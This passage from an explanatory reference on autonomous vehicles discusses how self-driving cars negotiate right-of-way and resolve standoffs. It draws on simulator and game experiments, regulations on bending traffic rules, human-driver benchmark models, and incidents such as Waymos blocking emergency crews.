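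Both comparisons are less impressive than they sound. The program given only a description was a very weak opponent, and a few collisions can greatly lower an average. A pair that earned 130 points in every safe game but collided in a quarter of its games would average only 35. The human pairs also had little reason to maximise their total, because each person's pay depended on how their own score ranked.

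The program instructed to avoid collisions is a fairer test. It beat the human pairs by about 28%, even though the same instructions had made the language models too cautious in the replayed games. The three principles improved on it by only 12%, so supporters of caution can fairly point out that this simple instruction achieved most of the gain.

Yang and colleagues also trained networks to copy the human players directly, and then had all the programs play each other. None of these copies did as well as the program with the three principles. The network that learned only from the best games did worse than those that also learned from mediocre or bad games. The researchers attribute this to its training games having no examples of how players recover when a game starts to go wrong.

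An engineer who deletes every awkward encounter from the recordings also deletes most of the examples of drivers recovering from a failed negotiation. A driver who misjudges her turn, brakes and lets the other car through has negotiated poorly, but the recording is useful because it shows how she corrected the mistake.

The paper goes too far in concluding that imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination. These networks learned from a few thousand games of about six seconds each, and a company with a large fleet has far more data to learn from.

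### How drivers felt about a responsive car

The Cornell-led study is more encouraging about learning from recordings. It appears to use the same simulator drives as Broaddus and colleagues, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other. Its responsive car imitated human drivers, having learned when to yield from an earlier experiment in which people drove against each other. It kept slowing down and checking the other driver's behaviour until its model indicated that it could go. Of the other two versions, one always yielded and one never did.

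Of the 56 people recruited, 50 finished and six stopped because of motion sickness. Participants wore a virtual reality headset and used a steering wheel and pedals to drive through four kinds of junction without traffic lights. In three, the two cars approached at right angles, and both went straight, both turned left, or one went straight while the other turned left. In the fourth, they approached from opposite directions and both turned left. Each person met all three versions of the car at every kind of junction, so they had 12 encounters.

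After each encounter, the drivers used five-point scales to rate how hesitant, relaxed and stressed they had felt. They said they had noticed the other car in 544 of the 600 encounters, and the analysis covers only those.

Yang and colleagues report the size of each effect as partial eta squared:

variation due to the car's behaviour / (variation due to the car's behaviour + unexplained variation)

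A value of 0.18 means that the car's behaviour explains 18% of the variation in the ratings that the other factors in the analysis don't explain. The differences below are in points on the five-point scale.

| Rating | Partial eta squared | Responsive compared with always-yield | Responsive compared with never-yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitance | 0.025 | 0.39 lower | No clear difference |
| Relaxation | 0.180 | 0.55 higher | 0.90 higher |
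| Stress | 0.151 | 0.49 lower | 0.78 lower |

The car's behaviour had a substantial effect on how relaxed and stressed the drivers felt. The layout of the junction mattered far less, with a partial eta squared of 0.017 for both ratings. The car's behaviour had a small effect on hesitance, and drivers were no less hesitant with the responsive car than with the one that never yielded. One driver explained that there is little to think about when a car is firmly going.

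The always-yield car made drivers the most hesitant, but that may be because of how it yielded. It slowed down, crept towards the junction at a constant speed and then drove through. One driver couldn't tell whether it would keep going or wait for her, and another called it "pushy aggressive". A car that stopped and stayed stopped might have been much clearer, so the result may not count against a policy of giving way when in doubt.

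The result also suggests that inching forward helps a car negotiate only if the car then responds to what the other driver does. This car kept the same slow speed whatever she did.

One participant said the always-yield car was like the Waymos in San Francisco. At hilly junctions, the participant and the Waymo had "stopped and stared at each other for up to 30 seconds", and the human driver usually went first. This is one person's undated memory, but it is a good description of a standoff between two cautious parties.

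The drivers also rated how closely each car's behaviour resembled real traffic, from 0 to 10. The responsive car averaged 8.3, the never-yield car 7.4 and the always-yield car 7.3. The never-yield car scored so well partly because New Yorkers often meet people who drive like that. One driver gave it a 10 but rated the encounter very stressful and complained that such drivers make everything unsafe.

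That answer shows the risk of training a car to drive in familiar ways. The driver expected the behaviour but strongly disapproved of it, and a car that learned from New York traffic could pick it up. The responsive car may have avoided this because its examples came from volunteers in an experiment, who may drive more politely than commuters.

The Beijing and New York results conflict less than they seem to. The New York car copied people only in deciding whether to go, while a standard formula controlled its speed, and the study compared it with two cars that followed crude rules. In Beijing, the systems that copied people had to choose their speed throughout, and they were compared with a program built on explicit principles. Neither study had the same people meet both a car that followed written principles and one that had learned from recordings.

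### What a road trial would have to measure

Nobody could get hurt in either experiment. A player who loses 150 points starts the next game, and a driver in a headset can safely find out whether the other car will stop. Soni and Fox's pedestrians, who faced a real but very slow vehicle, behaved as though a collision were only as bad as a 3-second delay.

Both experiments also involved only two road users at a time. On a real street, a car may have to work out who goes first with the driver opposite while a cyclist comes up on the right and a bus waits behind. The players in Beijing couldn't wave or change direction, and the New York experiment used drivers from only one city. Yang and colleagues expect their responsive car to do less well where driving habits differ.

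A road trial could compare two versions of a car's software on the same streets. Every morning, the company would randomly assign a version to each car so that both versions were tested in similar traffic. Researchers would count encounters instead of miles. An encounter could be any time the car and another road user would reach the same spot within three seconds of each other if neither changed speed.

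For each encounter, they would need to record:

- who had priority under the law, who went first, and how long it took before the order was clear
- whether both sides started together, or both waited for more than about five seconds
- how hard each side braked and how close they came to a collision
- how much time the encounter cost everyone, including people waiting behind

The car's logs contain most of this, but they can't show whether the other person was annoyed or frightened. The researchers could recruit local drivers and pedestrians in advance and ask them about their encounters with the car the same day.

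Such a trial could measure standoffs quickly. If one encounter in 1,000 ends in a standoff and the new software halves that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 encounters with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 cars running each version and 50 encounters per car per day, that would take about ten days.

A change in injury crashes would take much longer to detect. At Waymo's rate of 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, the researchers would need about 500 million miles with each version to have the same chance of detecting a 20% reduction. That is nearly five years of driving for the whole fleet. A short trial could therefore show that a less hesitant car gets stuck less often, but the researchers would have to rely on hard braking and near misses for early signs of danger.

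Police directions are too rare for a trial of this kind, so a company could test them on a closed track, with real officers and a truck that drives between them and the car. The tests should include a traffic break and an officer who leaves without waving the car on.

The street trial would also have to last for months, because people learn how the cars behave. The Tsinghua researchers deliberately prevented this kind of learning by mixing up the pairs and keeping them anonymous. But a robotaxi company sends thousands of cars that behave the same way past the same commuters every day. The trial should therefore compare its first month with its twelfth. If the new software works well at first but more drivers later go out of turn, they have probably learned how it behaves.

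## May a self-driving car bend a traffic rule to make room?

Even if a road trial showed that people welcome a car that breaks a traffic rule to make room for them, the company would still have to decide whether its cars may break the rule.

Suppose a driver catches up with a cyclist on a road with a solid center line. The opposite lane is empty, so she crosses the line, passes the cyclist with plenty of room and moves back. A mile later she puts two wheels over the line again to let a van out of a driveway. She has probably broken the law twice, but hardly anyone would mind.

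She made both decisions on the spot, about a road she could see, and she would answer for any mistake herself. A company that programs the same manoeuvre decides months in advance, for every car it runs. If it runs 3,000 cars and each passes two cyclists a day this way, the fleet makes about 2.2 million passes a year. If the cars are exactly as good at it as she is, and one pass in a million ends in a head-on crash, the fleet has about two such crashes a year. At two passes a day, she could expect one in about 1,400 years.

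This calculation leaves out the harm that crossing the line may prevent. A car that follows a cyclist for a mile can frighten him, and an impatient driver behind may try to overtake both at once.

### What eighteen experts expected

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put a similar case to 18 specialists, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. In their video, an automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting when it catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A double yellow line forbids crossing, and no safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty.

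Only one expert, the group's only legal specialist, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Others thought it should cross the line, because a long wait would disrupt traffic, make the cyclist uneasy and annoy the passenger. Nearly all the experts put safety first, but they disagreed about which choice was safer. They mostly treated obeying the law as a requirement that other reasons could override.

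The answers weren't a vote of 17 to 1, because the researchers asked what would happen next and why. The experts who said what ought to happen were volunteering an opinion. The paper names six who favoured crossing, but elsewhere describes one of them as believing that rules should be strictly followed. Several others expected the person in the car to take over and overtake, which a robotaxi passenger cannot do.

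An oncoming lane can also look empty when it isn't safe to enter. Suppose the car travels at 12 m/s (43 km/h) and the cyclist at 6 m/s. If the car pulls out 15 metres behind the cyclist and moves back in 15 metres ahead, it needs about six seconds and covers 73 metres. An oncoming car at the same speed covers another 73 metres in that time, so the self-driving car must see at least 146 metres of empty road before it pulls out. Authorities often paint a double line where drivers can't see that far. With a view of only 100 metres, the car should wait, even though following the cyclist for a kilometre would delay it by 83 seconds.

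One of the experts pointed out that British drivers may legally cross a solid white line to pass a slow cyclist. The Highway Code allows this if it is safe and the cyclist is travelling at 10 mph or less. Parliament doesn't have to rely on each driver to judge when the rule matters, because the rule includes this common exception and sets a speed that a car can measure. The cyclist in the example is travelling at about 13 mph, so a self-driving car would have to stay behind him.

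### What the law allows

California's rule for deploying self-driving cars makes an explicit exception for safety. The 2022 wording, which Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote, requires a manufacturer to certify that its technology is designed to comply with the Vehicle Code and local regulations "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of people in the car or others on the road.

A company could use this exception to justify passing the cyclist only if it could show that crossing the line was safer than staying behind him, not just that crossing was fairly safe. The van in the driveway is a harder case because its driver is in no danger and would only save time. The exception therefore suits allowance, where the car protects someone from harm, much better than courtesy.

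Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally", as Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains. The Act defines travelling legally as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so a car can meet this requirement even if it might occasionally commit one.

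The Act also requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the draft contains ten principles and that the consultation ran until 9 September 2026. According to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the draft covers five themes, including "obeying traffic rules" and "interaction with other road users". Those two themes conflict when a driver crosses a line on the road to help someone, as careful and competent drivers sometimes do.

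The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 members of the public in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Some drivers in Leicester wanted to add "considerate" to "careful and competent", and gave letting people out at junctions as an example. But participants agreed that a driver who breaks rules isn't careful and competent just because she arrives without incident.

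These wishes conflict at the solid line, but not at most junctions, where letting someone out breaks no law. The workshops were not a representative survey, so they can't show how most people in Britain would settle the conflict. They are still a useful check on the experts, who were much more willing to set the rule aside.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, mainly on motorways. It requires the system to obey the traffic rules of the country it is in, and to avoid crashes at least to the level at which "a competent and careful human driver could minimize ...". It doesn't generally permit the system to break a rule out of courtesy. It also hardly applies to the streets where the question comes up, because it was written for roads where cyclists and pedestrians aren't allowed. UN regulators have also drafted a wider regulation on automated driving for other kinds of road.

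### Rolling stops and school buses

In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their driver-assistance software could let them roll through stop signs. The driver still had to watch the road. According to Tesla's recall report to NHTSA, a car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the driver had switched the feature on. It did so only when the view was clear, every road at the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, and the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

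Many people roll through empty junctions the same way, often less carefully. Tesla knew of no crash that the feature had caused, but it agreed to a safety recall and removed the feature with a software update.

The recall was reasonable, because the feature saved only a few seconds and relied on the car having detected everyone. A full stop gives a driver time to see someone she missed at first. A car that has failed to detect a pedestrian can wrongly treat the junction as empty and skip the stop that would have protected the pedestrian.

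The rule about school buses leaves even less room for discretion. When a bus has its red lights flashing, a child may walk out from in front of it, where an approaching driver cannot see her. According to NHTSA, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus in September 2025 and then drove around the front of it while children were getting off. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible to the car from there. A human driver in that position might have been tempted to do the same.

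Waymo's recall that December does not seem to have fully solved the problem, since NHTSA opened its further inquiry in November 2026. The law makes drivers wait because a road can look clear when it isn't, so a road that looked clear does not excuse these violations. It is also no excuse that people do the same, as other drivers did in the Austin case.

A solid line mostly protects people from oncoming traffic, which a car can check for if it can see far enough ahead. Letting the car decide when to bend this kind of rule is easier to defend than letting it do so with a rule that protects people it cannot see.

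### Turning "careful and competent" into a model

To compare a self-driving car with a careful and competent driver, a regulator needs to know what that driver would have done. One method is to put a computer model of the driver in the same simulated situation as the car. If the model avoids a crash and the car doesn't, the car has fallen short of the standard. An annex to Regulation 157 describes two such models, both of which can respond only by braking.

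The threshold model reacts when a car in the next lane moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that lane. It waits 1.15 seconds, then brakes only if it would hit the other car within two seconds. If it is travelling at 25 m/s and a car at 20 m/s moves in 18 metres ahead, the gap shrinks by 5 metres a second, and the model does not brake until the gap is 10 metres. It then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s², close to an emergency stop, and matches the other car's speed about 7 metres behind it.

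The other model uses fuzzy logic to rate danger on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of reacting only when a fixed limit is crossed. When a crash is not imminent, it multiplies this rating by 4 m/s² to set the braking, so a rating of 0.5 produces a gentle 2 m/s². In an emergency, it can brake at up to 6 m/s².

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in. The recordings came from a study of more than 3,000 American volunteers. The researchers removed the human driver's braking from each recording, kept the other car on its original path, and let each model respond instead.

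The threshold model generally braked later than the humans had and crashed in three of the 38 cases, so a self-driving car could outperform that model and still do worse than an ordinary attentive driver. The fuzzy model braked substantially earlier, perhaps because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements.

The test is a little strict. Every human in it avoided a crash because the researchers chose near-crashes. They also left out cases in which the driver steered away. The three crashes are still a serious problem for a model that is supposed to represent a careful and competent driver, because such a driver should do at least as well as these volunteers.

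### Waymo's Reference Driver

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026, Nature Communications) describes a newer model that can steer as well as brake. Four of the seven authors work at Waymo and the others at Delft University of Technology. Waymo (2026) calls the model the Reference Driver and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes.

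The model repeats four steps:

1. It judges another car's distance and speed from how large the car looks and how quickly that image grows, so it is slow to notice gentle changes far away.
2. It imagines many ways in which the other car could move next, and gives more weight to those that follow traffic norms. If the other car breaks a norm, for instance by drifting across the line, the model stops assuming that it will behave.
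3. It adds up "surprise", a measure of how badly its current plan now fits what it wants. When the total reaches a threshold, it looks for a new plan.
4. It picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy, a score that in simplified form is −(how well the expected outcome fits its preferences + how much it expects to learn).

The model's preferences are to keep its speed, stay in its lane, avoid harsh braking or steering, avoid collisions or soften them, and keep a safe margin. In one simulated run at 15 m/s, the car ahead braked suddenly. The model took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to build up enough surprise, and 0.2 to move its foot to the brake. At 25 m/s with a shorter gap, it braked and steered towards the next lane.

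The model therefore gives staying in the lane a lower priority than avoiding a crash. This resembles the Californian exception, in which safety can justify breaking a rule.

The model also copies human limitations. In another test, an oncoming car drifted straight towards the driver. Most people in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs. When the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%.

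This is good evidence that the model behaves like a person, but regulators may want a car to drive better than a person does. Participants in the Department for Transport's workshops often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the incidents they discussed. They accepted this benchmark only once they understood that it was a higher standard than the average driver meets.

Koopman, who criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco blackout, objects to judging care mainly by how quickly a driver reacts. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* reports his view that a careful driver would slow down near a chaotic school drop-off before any child ran out. Waymo says its Reference Driver can also anticipate risks, but the three situations in the published tests all begin with another vehicle doing something dangerous.

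### Do the models include courtesy?

None of these models represents a driver who makes room for someone out of courtesy. The Reference Driver gives no weight to how long other people wait. In the published tests, it assumes that the other vehicle won't react to its actions, so it cannot represent two drivers settling who goes first. Waymo says the model could be extended to interactions between road users.

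Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe two other models from Waymo's researchers. The NIEON model represents how quickly an alert driver watching the danger would respond. The Surprise model measures how unexpected a car's braking or lane change is to the people around it.

| Model | What it represents | Does it include courtesy? |
|---|---|---|
| UN threshold model | Late, hard braking | No |
| UN fuzzy model | Braking in proportion to danger | No |
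| NIEON | How soon an alert driver responds | No |
| Reference Driver | When and how a driver brakes or steers | No |
| Surprise | How unexpected a car's movement is | Only indirectly |

The Surprise model comes closest to measuring politeness, because considerate drivers are usually easy to predict. But a driver who pushes in at the same junction every morning is also easy to predict, so a low surprise score doesn't show that a car is polite.

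In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) criticised simulated tests for concentrating on avoiding collisions and having no good way to judge driving as a whole. *Competent Human Drivers Models for Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists politeness and fairness among the things people expect of drivers, and adds that their importance varies with the situation and the local population.

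Engineers could measure how considerate a driver is using social value orientation, an angle that describes how much weight the driver gives to other people's time. But somebody would have to decide which angle a careful and competent driver has, and whether it varies from place to place.

### The Drivership proposal

Drivership, Waymo's test of good driving, includes courtesy. Waymo's researchers and their academic co-authors base it on what society thinks drivers ought to do, as far as a car physically and technically can. It covers behaviour that directly affects the risk of injury, and also "socially-aware" behaviour, which matters to other people but carries no clear risk.

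Fraade-Blanar and colleagues add a third kind of expectation, "furtherance", to the two they take from Bicchieri. It concerns something drivers could do to improve traffic, even if people don't yet demand it. After a minor collision on a motorway, for example, a driver might expect the other to flee and think that both ought to pull onto the shoulder. The furtherance expectation would be that both leave at the next exit and stop there, which could be safer still.

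The proposal treats traffic law as fundamental but does not demand a perfect record. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues reject the human rate of rule-breaking as a benchmark because it is too lax. They also warn that hard-coding every rule could leave out emergencies in which a driver has to break one to keep people safe. People don't always break rules for selfish reasons. In a survey of cyclists in Montreal, only 0.6% consistently followed traffic law, and the most common reasons for breaking it were to be safer or easier for drivers to see.

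They suggest testing whether a car can follow the rules, then monitoring it on the road to check that specified events happen at an acceptably low rate. This is more realistic than a promise never to break a rule, but somebody has to choose the rate. One violation every 10,000 miles, which may sound acceptable, would mean about 400 a week at Waymo's current mileage.

Drivership also depends on agreement about what drivers ought to do. In the cyclist's case, most of the experts who gave an opinion would cross the line, while the workshop participants would hold the violation against the driver. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues accept that society sometimes has no dominant view. A company could then easily mistake what its passengers want for what society expects, so the public should have a say in setting the limits.

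### Who answers for a harmful courtesy

Suppose a self-driving taxi puts two wheels over a solid line to let a van out, and an oncoming motorcyclist swerves and hits a wall. A human driver who did this could be fined, and her insurer would probably have to pay the motorcyclist. The taxi's passenger did nothing, and the van driver accepted an offer she had no reason to distrust. The taxi company chose the manoeuvre, so it should bear the main responsibility.

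Programming the manoeuvre in advance could weaken the company's legal position. American courts often treat breaking a traffic law as negligence in itself if the law exists to prevent that kind of crash. A driver can sometimes argue that she faced a sudden emergency, but a company that programmed the manoeuvre months earlier to save a van driver some time would struggle to make that argument.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the company behind an authorised vehicle answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives itself, and a person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for that driving. In California, officers who stopped a driverless car had nobody to ticket until July 2026. They can now send the manufacturer a notice that its car broke the law, and the manufacturer must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

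A self-driving car can obey every traffic rule and still contribute to an injury. For example, it might lawfully stop to let a pedestrian cross, and a driver in the next lane might then hit her. Investigators would have to ask whether the self-driving car could see that driver coming, and whether it did anything the pedestrian could have taken to mean that the whole road was clear.

### Strict compliance or licensed discretion?

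There is a good case for making self-driving cars obey every rule. Other people can predict a law-abiding car, and the police can check whether it obeyed the rules without knowing why it acted as it did. A company also has a financial reason to look for exceptions to the rules, because faster trips please its customers, while most of the added risk may fall on people outside the car.

The argument for discretion is that traffic law was written for drivers and police officers who use judgement. A car that never crosses a solid line could get stuck behind a broken-down lorry, or block an ambulance that needs another half metre to pass. A fleet's driving behaviour is also easier to correct than that of human drivers. Tesla, for example, could remove its rolling stop from every car with an update.

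Narrow, public exceptions seem better than a ban or a general permission to use common sense. The British 10 mph rule is a good model, since anyone can read it and a car can check whether it applies. A company could propose a new exception to the regulator, listing the conditions its cars would check and giving evidence that following the rule does more harm than breaking it. The company would then record every use, and the regulator could withdraw the exception if the cars used it too often or hurt someone.

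Passing the cyclist when the road ahead is clearly visible for a long way might qualify, because staying behind him is also risky. The van probably wouldn't, since it can wait for a gap. Tesla's rolling stop wouldn't qualify, despite its careful conditions, because it protected nobody. Driving past a stopped school bus should never qualify in normal traffic, however empty the road looks. An officer's instruction already overrides many ordinary rules, so the car doesn't need a new exception to obey one, but it does have to understand the officer.

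## What a car needs when negotiation fails

Most standoffs can be resolved without breaking a rule. At the four-way stop, the self-driving car may lawfully go first or let the human go first, and it is stuck because neither has gone. A social fallback would have to get the car moving again, or at least out of the way.

The six steps below are this reference's own synthesis and do not come from a published standard.

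| Step | What the car must sense or remember | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice that the encounter has stalled | When each side arrived, who moved last, how often both have started and stopped | It mistakes a queue for a standoff, or restarts its timer at every small movement |
| 2. Check whether waiting is safe | Anything approaching, sirens, rail tracks, and whom it is blocking | It treats a stationary car as a safe car |
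| 3. Make one clear offer or claim by moving | Room to stop again, and which signal it has given | The movement is ambiguous or too small to notice |
| 4. Withdraw if the other side refuses | Whether the other road user is still coming | It tries again at once, and both start together |
| 5. Free the space | Room behind and beside it, and where the other person wants to go | It gets stuck halfway and blocks more of the road |
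| 6. Ask for help within a time limit | How long it has waited, and a safe move it can make without an answer | No answer comes, or the car rejects the advice |

The car has to repeat the safety check throughout the negotiation, because a fire engine can arrive while the car is waiting for a reply. If waiting becomes dangerous, the car should stop negotiating and free the space.

A timer for detecting a stall should restart only when somebody has left the junction. The cyclist who held up Google's early car kept wobbling to stay upright, so a timer that restarted at each wobble would never have run out. In *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, a woman describes waiting 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a traffic light before she called the police. This is one driver's account, but a timer of any sensible length would have run out long before then.

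### The freezing robot problem

A car can also get stuck even when nobody refuses to give way, because its planner finds no safe path. Trautman and Krause described this "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). It arises when a planner treats people as moving obstacles that will not cooperate.

Suppose a car is waiting to turn right across a crosswalk, where people are walking in a steady stream, 4 metres apart. The planner predicts that each person will keep going at 1.4 m/s, give or take 0.5 m/s. Four seconds from now, each of them could be anywhere along a 4-metre stretch. Together these stretches cover the whole crosswalk, so the planner treats every path as unsafe until the stream ends.

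More accurate predictions would not help much. At 2 m/s, a car 4.5 metres long takes nearly four seconds to clear a crosswalk 3 metres wide. Each person walks more than 5 metres in that time, so no gap would stay open long enough even if the planner had everyone's exact path.

People get through crowds like this because others slow down a little or step aside. Trautman and Krause argued that planners froze because they left out this cooperation, and that reducing the uncertainty about each person would not cure it. Their alternative was to predict everyone's paths jointly, including the robot's own. In simplified form, for a car and one pedestrian:

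probability of a pair of paths ∝ P(car's path) × P(pedestrian's path) × ψ

The factor ψ (psi) is close to 0 if the two paths come too near each other and close to 1 if they don't. Suppose that without this factor, the pedestrian has a 90% chance of keeping her pace and a 10% chance of slowing down, and the car is equally likely to go or wait. Let ψ be 0.01 if the car goes and she keeps her pace, and 1 otherwise.

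| | She keeps her pace | She slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0045 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| **Car waits** | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |

If the car goes, the chance that she slows down is now 0.05/0.0545, or about 92%. The planner has found a path, so the car is no longer frozen.

That jump from 10% to 92% should also worry engineers, because the car hasn't detected her slowing down. The 92% figure depends on the assumption that people avoid collisions, and she can't avoid a car she hasn't noticed. Joint prediction therefore justifies rolling forward slowly to see whether she makes room, but not driving on as if she already had.

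Trautman and Krause tested their model on recordings of pedestrians, who couldn't react to the robot. The drivers in the recent New York simulator study could, and the responsive car suited them better than the one that always yielded. But each driver met one car at an otherwise empty junction, which is much easier than a crowd.

Crowds still stop self-driving cars on real roads. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles* reports that officials showed a video of a Waymo stopped among pedestrians on the night of a mass shooting. An observer can't tell whether the car's planner had run out of safe paths or had a good reason to wait.

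### The shuttle that stopped in time

On 8 November 2017, a self-driving shuttle and a delivery truck that was backing into an alley collided in Las Vegas (NTSB, *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, 2019). It was the shuttle's first day of carrying passengers, and an attendant was on board.

The shuttle detected the truck 45 metres away, tracked it continuously and started to slow at 30 metres. When the shuttle was 3.1 metres from the truck and had almost stopped, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. The truck kept coming while the attendant and passengers waved and the attendant struck the window with his palm. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre hit it, causing minor damage and no injuries.

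The truck driver had seen the shuttle and assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away. He then looked the other way, towards a pedestrian in the alley. Police cited him for backing into an alley that only allowed traffic out. The NTSB listed his manoeuvre and his expectation that the shuttle would stop as the probable cause, and the attendant's lack of ready access to the manual controls as a contributing factor.

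The shuttle waited, as a cautious vehicle should, but waiting did not help during the next eleven seconds. The truck covered the last 3 metres at an average of about 0.3 m/s, so software that kept checking whether waiting was safe could have given several seconds' warning.

A horn would have been the clearest signal, but it was on a hand-held controller that the attendant had left in a storage space. The operator later told attendants to keep the controller within reach. The shuttle could travel in either direction, so it could also have backed away if the road behind it was clear. Five seconds at 1 m/s would have opened up another 5 metres. But the emergency stop had turned off the motor and applied the brakes, and the attendant said he had very little time to switch to manual mode.

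Waymo programmed its cars to honk when another car reverses too close to them. IBTimes UK's *Driverless Electric Cars Spotted Pulling Out of Parking Spaces* reports that in 2024, many Waymos sharing a parking lot in San Francisco honked at each other through the night and woke the neighbours, and Waymo had to update the software. Honking works on a truck driver who is looking the wrong way, but it served little purpose between Waymos.

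In a more recent case, the car did move in time. On 17 November 2026, a Waymo in San Diego stopped on trolley tracks, apparently after a wrong turn, and the crossing barriers came down. The car reversed through a lowered barrier and cleared the tracks as the train approached, according to Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier After Getting Stuck*. It should not have been on the tracks, but breaking a barrier was clearly better than staying there. The Waymo that stopped on US 101 faced a less obvious danger and stayed where it was.

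### Getting out of an emergency crew's way

On 14 September 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin blocked a fire engine that was trying to turn into a hotel driveway, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026). A hotel guest filmed the standoff, and a human supervisor had to step in. The account is brief and second-hand, and it gives no duration and no response from Waymo or the fire department, so it is weak evidence about why the car didn't clear the way.

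Clearing the way for a fire engine is hard when the engine is turning into a driveway. Drivers who hear a siren usually pull over to the kerb, but stopping in front of the driveway would block the engine. A self-driving car has to work out where the engine is going from its turn signal, its angle and perhaps a firefighter pointing.

A better-documented case happened in the same city on 1 March 2026, after the mass shooting on Sixth Street. According to The Austin Chronicle, an ambulance service commander told the city that about eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo stopped across Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, which had to take another route. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a bystander video in which a woman pleads with the car to go. About 30 seconds into the video, an officer arrives and scans a code on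 the car to contact Waymo.

Waymo told CBS News (*Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*) that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. It inched forward but stayed across the road until the officer got in and drove it away. The head of the ambulance service said he didn't believe the delay had affected any patients, because crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds.

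If Waymo's account is right, the car detected the problem and judged correctly that it should not wait, but then chose a U-turn that blocked the road. A U-turn puts a car sideways across both lanes, so it is a poor choice when people may step in front of the car halfway through. An Atlanta passenger described a similar failure in Attack of the Fanboy's *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot*. His Waymo stopped in the middle of a three-point turn, and a remote helper told him that the car was "not taking my suggestion". Sideways cars make memorable videos, so these cases don't show how often such turns fail. They do suggest that before a car starts to free the space, it should compare how much of the road it blocks now with how much it would block if it had to stop halfway.

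Help also has to arrive before others need the space the car is occupying. In Dallas in 2026, a Waymo was in the way of crews responding to an apartment explosion. Firehouse's *Waymo Car Blocks Dallas First Responders from Getting to Explosion* reports that a remote employee told a deputy constable the system had "a minor issue" and eventually unlocked the car so he could drive it away. According to Guessing Headlights' *A Dallas Deputy Constable Had to Physically Drive a Leaderless Waymo*, he waited over a minute for an answer and another two minutes and eight seconds for control of the car. Waymo said other traffic could still get past.

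Much of that delay came after a human had answered, so a faster hotline would have solved only part of the problem. A company could let emergency crews unlock a blocked car with a code or a key. This would save minutes, but thieves could steal the code or key and use it to take cars. California has instead set deadlines. Besides the 30-second limit for answering emergency crews, its rules from July 2026 give cars two minutes to leave an area after an order to keep out, according to Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*.

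### When both cars drive themselves

On 6 December 2025, three empty Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco, and residents couldn't drive out. Waymo said in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* that two of the cars had made "minor contact at low speed" while turning round. The third was coming the other way and appeared to stop when it sensed them, according to KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* reports that the street cleared only after a Waymo employee arrived.

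Staying put may have made sense for the two cars that touched, since a collision can damage a car or hurt someone. The third car had no such reason to stay, but it was waiting for the other two, which were not going to move. Ending the standoff required noticing that waiting was pointless, not working out which car should go first.

An undated clip shows something closer to a failed negotiation. Two Waymos meet head-on in a street with room for only one, and each repeatedly tries to edge past. The person who posted it called it "10 minutes of amusement", according to *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* on the trade blog DM News. This is thin evidence, but we would expect this behavior from two copies of the same program in the same position, because whatever makes one car edge forward makes the other do it too, and then both stop.

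The cars could break the tie by chance. After a failed start, each picks a waiting time of 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds at random. The car with the shorter time goes, and the other sees it move and waits. The times match in 4 of the 16 equally likely pairs, so the cars clash again 25% of the time, and twice in a row 6.25% of the time (0.25 × 0.25). When the times differ, the first car sets off after 1.7 seconds on average. Early Ethernet networks settled clashes between computers in a similar way, but doubled the range of waiting times after each clash. If the cars did that, they would clash twice in a row about 3% of the time (0.25 × 0.125).

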